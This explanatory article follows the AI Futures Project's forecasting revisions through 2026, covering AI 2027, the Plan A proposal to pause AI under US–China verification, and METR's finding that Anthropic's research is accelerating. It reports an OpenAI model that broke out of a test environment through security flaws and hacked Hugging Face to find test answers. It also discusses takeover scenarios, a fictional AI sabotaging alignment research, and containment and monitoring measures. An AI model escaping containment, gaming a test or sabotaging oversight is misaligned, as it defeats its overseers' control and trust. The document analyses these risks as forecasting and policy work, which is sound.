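Superintelligence is a harder milestone than TED-AI, so it can't arrive first. Yet the single run has superintelligence arriving in 2034, about two years before the same model's median date for TED-AI, because a single run leaves out the long delays that pull the median later. The model did produce the 2034 date, but it was not the model's median, and neither man had offered it as his own forecast.

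On a like-for-like comparison, the forecasters' own medians for AGI moved by two to four years, less than the nearly seven years that the reports suggested for superintelligence.

The group accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of mode with median "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It wrote the post partly because other readers had been confused too. It was less apologetic about the website, where a note in the top left corner had said whose settings produced the dates, but it still changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

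That seems a fair division of responsibility, though perhaps a little generous to the group. The group had named the project after the year it considered most likely, and for more than seven months the front page gave the later medians only in a footnote. It had also publicly presented the model with Lifland's settings, though journalists were bound to associate the model with Kokotajlo. A careful reporter could have avoided each of the reporting mistakes, but only by reading several pages closely and knowing why a mode, a median and a median-parameter run differ.

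### Objections about real-world inertia

Some of the experts in the January coverage doubted the story regardless of its dates. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, told reporters that AI's progress had been uneven and that many people were moving their forecasts later. According to eWeek, he argued that a scenario like AI 2027 would need AI with far more practical skill, and that the inertia of institutions, infrastructure and politics would slow everything down.

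Murray's point about skill applies to the first steps of the scenario, in which AI automates coding and then research. An AI that does well on tidy test problems may still fail at long, messy projects. The forecasters already took this gap seriously, and Kokotajlo had moved his median later because of it before publication. The gap is a good argument for later dates, but it doesn't show that AI will never acquire the skills.

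Society's inertia barely slows those early steps, because OpenBrain automates its own research in its own data centres and doesn't have to win over customers or wait for other industries to reorganise. Real companies have the same plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's internal goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that it might fail completely.

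Inertia matters much more outside the data centre. The robot economy needs land, mines, power lines and permits, and the special economic zones in AI 2027 get round only the permits. If Murray is right, building that economy would take longer, so a misaligned AI would depend on human workers for longer and have reason to put off killing anyone. People might also have more chances to notice what was happening and take back control, if they had not already handed over the important decisions.

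Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, argued in eWeek that nobody can simply insert a superintelligent computer into armies and governments, which have developed over decades. This directly challenges the step in the takeover story where officials hand AI more and more power.

AI 2027 partly answers Castagna's objection, because Agent-5 begins by advising the people who already run institutions rather than replacing the institutions. A president can start taking advice from a chatbot without reorganising any department. The objection is stronger against the rapid military buildup in 2028, which uses AI-designed weapons and robots. That buildup requires procurement, training and changes in command, and good advice to leaders does not make all of those happen at once.

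Kokotajlo rejected the general claim that AI forecasters underestimate how slowly the physical world changes. He told Collier he used to believe it, but better evidence now suggested "it's a myth". In 2021 he had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and he put the real number in the billions. He had also predicted that AI would not yet be adding to economic growth, so he thought he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how fast AI would spread.

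Collier pointed out that this was evidence about the spread of software, and that she had asked about physical things. Kokotajlo conceded that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, but replied that factories were only one example and that he had never forecast a world full of robots. His reply shows that he was not wrong about robots in 2021, but it leaves the January objections mostly unanswered. Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute, whereas a chip factory takes years to build, and the industrial part of AI 2027 is more like building a factory.

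A failed prediction in his 2021 essay also supports Castagna. He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to split Americans by 2026 into camps with separate technology, liberals on one set of platforms and conservatives on another, but that basically did not happen. He usually explained this by saying that governments, companies and political parties had been slower to exploit the technology than he feared. By the time of the interview he was no longer sure, since successful manipulation might be hard for outsiders to see. If his usual explanation is correct, though, powerful institutions were slow to adopt AI even where it would have served their interests.

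Kokotajlo also argued more broadly against treating slow change as the default. He said many economists assume that no economy can grow by more than 10% a year because none has done so before. He argued that the same reasoning two hundred years ago would have ruled out the growth that followed the Industrial Revolution, and that the rate of growth has been rising over the long run. Collier replied that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo agreed, but said that people still have to choose which historical trend to extend and justify their choice.

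## February to August 2026: earlier dates and a plan to delay superintelligence

Between February and August 2026, the AI Futures Project reversed much of the delay it had added to its forecasts in December, this time mainly because of new evidence about AI. In July it published a plan for preventing the kind of takeover that AI 2027 describes.

### How 2025 compared with the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on 12 February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked dated numbers from their own AI 2027 story against events. For each number they estimated a pace of progress, where 100% means reality kept up with the story and 50% means it moved half as fast. Combining the results by category gave figures between 58% and 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%.

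| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion for OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI had reached it by October |

The first of these predictions was far off. The best score was 72% at the start, and AI 2027 predicted it would rise by 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5.

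Some of the other comparisons depend on which baseline is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model set to AI 2027's speed, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve on the published graph, which had a bug. AI's speed-up of software research was also behind the forecast, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. By their new estimate, AI at the end of 2025 helped about as much as they had originally thought it did at the start of the story.

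Stretching the AI 2027 timeline to match the slower pace gives new dates. In the scenario, takeoff lasts through 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending 33 months after. At 65% of that speed, it would start after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the window to mid-2028 through mid-2030. By July, newer data suggested a pace nearer 75%.

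The start date for takeoff depends on how the predictions are averaged. When the two men combined individual predictions instead of categories, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they trusted these figures less. Without the adjustment for slower growth, takeoff would start in May 2027 at a pace of 84% and in April 2028 at a pace of 58%.

The end date also depends on assuming that takeoff will be slower than in the story by the same proportion as the years before it. Nothing that happened in 2025 tests this, because AI was not yet doing much of the research. Neither forecaster simply adopted the stretched version. Kokotajlo's median takeoff was about one year, half the adjusted window, and Lifland's was about two years.

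They also judged that most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were on pace. AI 2027 had expected personal assistants that could order a burrito but that few people used, while coding agents quietly began to change programming. That is close to what happened. But AI in this part of the story is still an impressive, unreliable product, so AI 2027 could be right about all of it and still be wrong about misalignment or takeover.

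### The April update

On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. These changes came mostly from watching AI improve, whereas the December delay had come mostly from repairing the old model.

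METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements that showed a faster trend, and three new models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. In December, Kokotajlo had suspected that this growth was temporary. The forecasters had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put the figure at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Ten doublings take 15 fewer months at 4 months each than at 5.5.

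Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower this to one year. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months. This has the weakest support of the changes, because neither figure is based on a measurement.

Many programmers were also paying for coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing tenfold a year after it passed $10 billion.

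Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to the opinions of AI company researchers, some of whom expected automated research even sooner and said so in private too. If nobody at the companies believed AI could replace their programmers by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do believe it must count slightly in its favour. The group also noted that many other researchers expected automated research to take longer.

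The most likely dates had probably moved less than the medians over the previous year. Shortly before the April update, Lifland told AXRP that his and Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029. He thought Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, on 9 July. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, describes what they think governments should do, though they do not expect governments to do it. They do predict that the consequences in the story would follow if governments tried. According to the launch post, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario if the United States and China had not acted.

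Plan A is much more direct about the danger than the December update. Larsen and his co-authors expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and think the companies have no adequate plan for controlling it. If the race continues, they "do not expect humans to maintain effective control" of superintelligent AI. They give no date for the loss of control, but they clearly still believe in the takeover part of the AI 2027 story.

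They also worry that if alignment succeeds, a handful of people, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them in ways that amount to taking over the world. AI Futures Project now summarises AI 2027 as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The concentration of power presumably refers to the slowdown ending, in which a small committee controls the AI. The group had called that ending a utopia, with reservations, in 2025, but by 2026 saw it as one of the two outcomes to avoid.

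#### How the delay would work

The plan begins with a deal between the United States and China in 2029. Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check that the other is complying. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a co-author this time, sets out the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
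2. They track down existing chips, using sales records and the fact that big data centres are hard to hide. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can monitor what the other is running.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as good as the best human experts, and put vast numbers of copies to work on alignment.
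6. When they are very sure that they have solved alignment, around 2040 in the story, they let AI advance to superintelligence.

AI companies stay in business throughout, but they have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained AI) so that outsiders can check their work. Publication also lets other companies and countries catch up, which makes it harder for anyone to monopolise the technology.

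Safety during the pause does not depend on the AIs being aligned. They run in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Without a race, companies also have no reason to adopt AI that reasons in a form humans can't read, which was one of the main causes of trouble in AI 2027. Alexander accepts that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

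Plan A makes any computing power added after the deal easy to destroy, so that a broken deal doesn't lead to the faster race that Kokotajlo feared. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo describes kill switches that each country holds over the other's new data centres. Alternatively, each country could build where its rival can reach the data centres without starting a world war, with America building in Mongolia and China in Canada.

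Going too slowly is also dangerous. Arms-control treaties tend to lapse, and the group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could set off its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make it possible to train dangerous AI on small, easily hidden computers. The plan is therefore meant to finish within a decade or two, although the pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved.

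Change would still seem fast under the plan. In the scenario, economies grow by up to 100% a year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036 or 2037. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers".

#### Which parts of the takeover story it would change

| Step in the race ending | Plan A's response |
|---|---|
| AI research automates itself and reaches superintelligence within months | Both governments enforce a ceiling and raise it gradually |
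| Fear of China keeps OpenBrain racing | Each country can see that the other is keeping to the ceiling |
| Overseers have warning signs but no proof | Companies publish their methods, outsiders study the AI, and rival AIs monitor it |
| A misaligned AI designs its successor | AI still does most of the alignment research, but at human level, under guard and over years |
| Officials come to depend on AI they can't check | Governments hand AI control of matters such as nuclear weapons, but only after solving alignment |

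Plan A tries to end the race and the secrecy. It keeps the two most dangerous transfers in the story, from one AI to its successor and from people to AI, and relies on time and supervision to make them safe.

Nate Soares of MIRI objects to this part in a response that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Soares calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people working on alignment with AI's help would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks that probably nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that people who had spent ten years preparing to build it would be unlikely to accept that.

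Plan A's partial answer is to have AIs with separate training check one another's work. Kokotajlo hopes that these AIs could eventually develop systems simple enough for people to understand or even prove safe. This should help against an AI that deliberately sabotages the research, as Agent-4 does. It helps much less if the AIs and the humans make the same honest mistake, because the checks would then miss it. Permission to extend the pause is useful only if somebody recognises the mistake.

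Soares would prefer what the group calls Plan S, a complete shutdown of frontier AI development. Larsen and his co-authors are sympathetic but think a shutdown would be hard to agree on and would not last. Soares doesn't think attempting Plan A would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

Other critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. He attributed the disagreement to very different intuitions between people who think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful and people, like him, who don't. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence probably is coming soon, agrees that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose the plan, because for them it would have drawbacks and no benefit.

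The politics may be the weakest part. A reader of the launch post argued that a government convinced of the danger would nationalise the AI companies rather than leave superintelligence to them, and that it has legal precedents and probably public support for doing so. That would concentrate power further, the opposite of Plan A's aim. Mowshowitz tells people who say that neither country would ever agree to find a better alternative. That is a reasonable request, but it doesn't make a deal more likely, and the group itself thinks the plan probably won't happen.

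Kokotajlo was already revising the plan by the end of July. He now thought the United States should regulate its companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

By then Kokotajlo also had a real example of an AI escaping control. An OpenAI model had used previously unknown security flaws to break out of a test environment, then hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to its test. According to 80,000 Hours, he saw this as a combination of several familiar kinds of misbehaviour. The model was apparently trying to get a good score, and he has long thought AI with longer-term goals much more dangerous. So the incident is good evidence that companies can fail to contain their AI, but weaker evidence that AI will want to take over.

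### The August update

On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) updated the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They no longer wanted to rely mainly on METR's time horizon, which the December model had used to predict when an automated coder would arrive. It was still unclear what horizon an automated coder needs and how much the trend would steepen, the two doubts Kokotajlo had raised in December. METR's tests had also become too easy for the best models, which made any steepening hard to see.

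#### Extrapolating coding uplift

Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 measures AI's contribution. The simple version of the method assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder.

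| Months from August 2026 | Uplift minus 1 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 21 | 19 | 20 |

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The method's main attraction is that the date depends less on the threshold chosen for an automated coder. The full AI Futures Model puts an automated coder's uplift at 32 in the median case, and using that figure instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. With time horizons, Kokotajlo's uncertainty about the threshold had made the date uncertain by several years.

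The starting point is harder to estimate. A METR study from February found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4 in an internal survey in April. If the true figure is 1.2 and everything else is unchanged, the automated coder arrives about a year later, in May 2029.

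Lifland and colleagues estimated the doubling time from changes in Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That implies a doubling every two months. They lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the later figure, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but if they always exaggerate by the same proportion, the growth rate is still right. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

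#### Revenue and the combined forecast

The other new method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, roughly a year's progress. The forecasters extend this relationship, with some slowing, and guess how much the leading company will be earning when it has an automated coder. The method therefore combines reliable revenue figures with an unreliable guess, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

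Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and adjusted the result.

| Forecaster | Median before April | Median in April | Median in August | 10% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 | October 2070 |

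All these dates are for the automated coder. They had become only slightly earlier since April, but the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them because the three methods produced similar results. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement. He moved his date another month earlier because events were running at about 75% of AI 2027's speed, a pace that would put the automated coder in mid-2027.

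The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledged that a wish to confirm existing views might have influenced the choices. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own inputs for it.

Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, suggested that timelines may depend partly on alignment. A company can't replace its programmers with AI whose judgement and honesty it doubts, however well the AI writes code. If those qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, growth in uplift could slow.

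The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group had not been clear about this before, and its members had been making different assumptions. A deal like Plan A would therefore delay the dates without making the forecasts wrong.

### Takeoff in the August model

The new model includes the delay between AI researchers discovering a better algorithm and the company benefiting from it, which the old model left out. The company first has to train a model with the algorithm, and training takes time even when research is very fast. Including this delay lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. Halstead suspected there were more such delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he made the step from automated coder to TED-AI take at least six months.

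Lifland also made two changes in the opposite direction, which make a taste-only singularity more likely. An unpublished study of research taste had suggested that AI was improving at it faster than he thought, so he raised his estimates of how fast it improves and how much the best researchers' taste is worth.

He still expected a faster takeoff than the model predicts, for the same main reason as in December. He told AXRP that his median time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years. That estimate came out on 3 August, but he gave it before the April update, while he still expected the automated coder in about 2032.

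## November 2026: the forecast returns to 2027

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably be able to do all of an AI company's research in 2027, as it does in AI 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters changed their minds for several reasons, the biggest being a METR report on how fast research was going at Anthropic.

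### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

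METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the historical pace, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

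The data include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make some of the acceleration an illusion, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

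*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Most of the reasons for that guess are secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can therefore argue about the 1.9 but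 must largely take the 80% on trust. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena the full report.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. In an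 amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

### What a speed-up of 1.7 means

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's two numbers that AI is making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This fits a simple calculation in which speed-ups multiply. If AI contributes 80% of a doubling, its speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Giving AI 80% of the extra pace instead would make its speed-up 1.8, a similar figure. METR's uncertainty about the total acceleration matters much more. By the multiplicative formula, a total of 1.3 would mean a speed-up from AI of only 1.2, and a total of 3 would mean 2.4.

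The group stresses that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra explains why, using the example of a doubling. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms, and faster research speeds up only the algorithmic improvements. To double the overall pace while training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

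The same calculation works for a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress. If algorithms account for half of all progress, as AI 2027 assumed, they have to improve 2.4 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. Researchers then have to work nearly six times as fast.

Even that is probably too low for a company that has been moving quickly for months, because it uses up the easy ideas sooner and needs more and more research to keep the same pace. Cotra roughly guesses that researchers now need a 10x speed-up, close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

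The group estimates that this puts reality five months ahead of AI 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo thought events were moving at about 75% of the story's speed. The new comparison covers only one of the story's predictions, AI's effect on the pace of research.

The multipliers in AI 2027 don't make this lead obvious, because they also measure only algorithmic progress and the story's multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, which is higher than the 2.4 above. But the two figures use different baselines. AI 2027 compares a company that has AI with the same company at the same moment without it, while METR compares the present with the past. Once the easy ideas are gone, a company without AI would progress more slowly than it used to, so a gain of 2.4 over the past corresponds to a higher multiplier on AI 2027's measure. How much higher depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which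 nobody knows well, so the five-month lead is less precise than it looks.

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Mowshowitz, who was surprised that so many people were surprised, reported that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

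### Dates for the automated researcher

The November update focuses on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers obsolete. Lifland and colleagues estimated its date in several ways.

| Method | What it does | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
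| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing gain in research speed from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Simulates the feedback loop, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

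Most of the simpler methods leave out further speed-up from automation. The research-taste method, for example, assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, and it still predicts SAR by the end of 2027. It gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in the inputs and one that doesn't. The labour method assumes steady exponential growth, which may be too cautious, but people may also exaggerate how much AI helps them.

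The method based on index points gives two dates because it is unclear how much AI was helping a year ago. If the self-reported figures are right, AI was already helping noticeably, and the date is December 2027. If AI was contributing almost nothing, all of the speed-up has happened since then, so the trend is steeper and the date is July 2027.

For the filtered model, the group ran the existing AI Futures Model with the same ranges of inputs, kept only the simulations with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026, and looked at when those reached SAR. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, because simulations that meet only the November condition typically grow faster and so reach SAR sooner.

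February 2027 is the least convincing of these dates. Few simulations survived because the model gave the result a very low probability, and filtering assumes that the model is right about everything else. In the median surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, it reached that level in May 2030. The September 2026 date is inferred from the fast progress rather than measured, and filtering would produce it even if the real cause were something the model leaves out.

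The other methods are more persuasive together, but they share much of their evidence. Anthropic supplied both the automation figures and most of the data behind METR's estimate, so an error in its data could move several of the dates in the same direction. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

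After weighing everything, all the forecasters in the group expected SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually everything, would arrive before 2028. Lifland's forecast changed the most. In January, his median for TED-AI had been 2035. In Lifland and colleagues' August forecast, his median for an automated coder, a much lower bar than SAR, was still January 2030.

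The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

#### What the August model got wrong

The forecasters considered both wrong inputs and wrong structure as reasons their model had failed, but they called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations involves coding by AI that is just short of an automated coder.

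If the mistake is there, the December revision may have made it worse, because much of the delay it added to the forecast came from lowering the estimate of how much AI helps at this stage. The group was right to fix the bug behind part of that change, but the old model may have been closer to the truth, though partly for bad reasons.

### A call to pause, but no takeover date

Like the December update, the November one has no model of alignment, but in it Lifland and colleagues write that companies "are not on track to align a SAR". They say that if a misaligned SAR goes on to improve AI, it will put humanity "in an extremely bad position". In AI 2027, this is the point when Agent-4 designs its successor.

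They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially. Ideally, they want the whole industry to pause first and an international agreement like the one in AI 2040 to follow. They also worry that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself, much as Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in the story.

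METR's report is about how fast AI is improving, so it supports the case for urgency more than the claim that companies can't align a SAR. That claim rests on other evidence and on views the group already held. But if the group was right about alignment before November, there is now much less time to do anything about it.

The update's summary gives dates for SAR and TED-AI but not for an AI takeover or human extinction. Kokotajlo came closer to giving a date on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced him as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he did not think it likely that everyone would be dead in a couple of years. He said that unless AI companies slow down substantially, "probably we will lose control", with misaligned AIs "running the show in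 a couple years".

That would put the loss of control at around the end of 2028, a year later than in AI 2027. The estimate is a rough one made in conversation, and it assumes that companies don't slow down. He thought full automation of AI research was only "slightly more likely than not" in 2027, and mentioned 2028 and 2029 as alternatives.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI may have caused much less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

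METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli considers a case where experiment compute grew to twice its usual trend. A model by Greenblatt implies that this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic did expand its experiments, since a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they get more done.

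A factor of 1.24 would not account for a doubling, because it leaves a factor of 1.6 unexplained. But if the true acceleration is nearer 1.5, which is within METR's range, experiment compute would explain about half of it.

If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, it is also unclear whether to attribute the resulting progress to AI or to the extra chips used for experiments. Forecasters need to separate the two because a company has a limited number of chips to move into experiments, but AI's help might keep growing.

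Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls, in which Anthropic employees used Slack emoji reactions to report how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli's own explainer and Cotra had both used them to show that AI could account for the acceleration.

In the explainer, Tadepalli had found that making researchers seven times as fast would be enough to speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6. On Tadepalli's assumptions, seven times the speed is worth about fifty times the staff, because people working side by side get in one another's way. If so, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI, but Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree.

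OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI rather than GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that using frontier AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12.

This survey is better evidence than the polls, because people who would readily say "twelve times" might hesitate to claim they are 1,100% more productive. But it measures something slightly different, the gain over GPT-5.2. That was already a capable coding model, so the answers leave out the help it would give. OpenAI may also be getting less from AI than Anthropic is. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is probably higher than the survey implies, but not much higher.

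The sceptical figures, a factor of 1.24 from experiments and 1.12 from AI, multiply to about 1.4, which is what METR found when it included all developers' models. This is a reasonable alternative to METR's account, based on the published numbers. But METR's researchers had seen evidence that their critics had not, and still thought AI was the main cause.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind, which many people had written off. In the autumn, its Gemini 4 models largely closed the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, even though DeepMind's reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Tadepalli argues that if better internal models speed up research so much, the companies that have them should have pulled further ahead. He concedes that the gap between the companies' unreleased models might not have closed.

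### Would the feedback loop keep accelerating?

Even if AI caused the recent speed-up, it might not lead to an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, who with Houlden had earlier estimated a roughly 60% chance of accelerating progress, examines this question in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn makes AI more capable still.

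| Stage of the loop | How METR's report changed Davidson's view |
|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger |
| More research effort makes AI more capable | A bit stronger |

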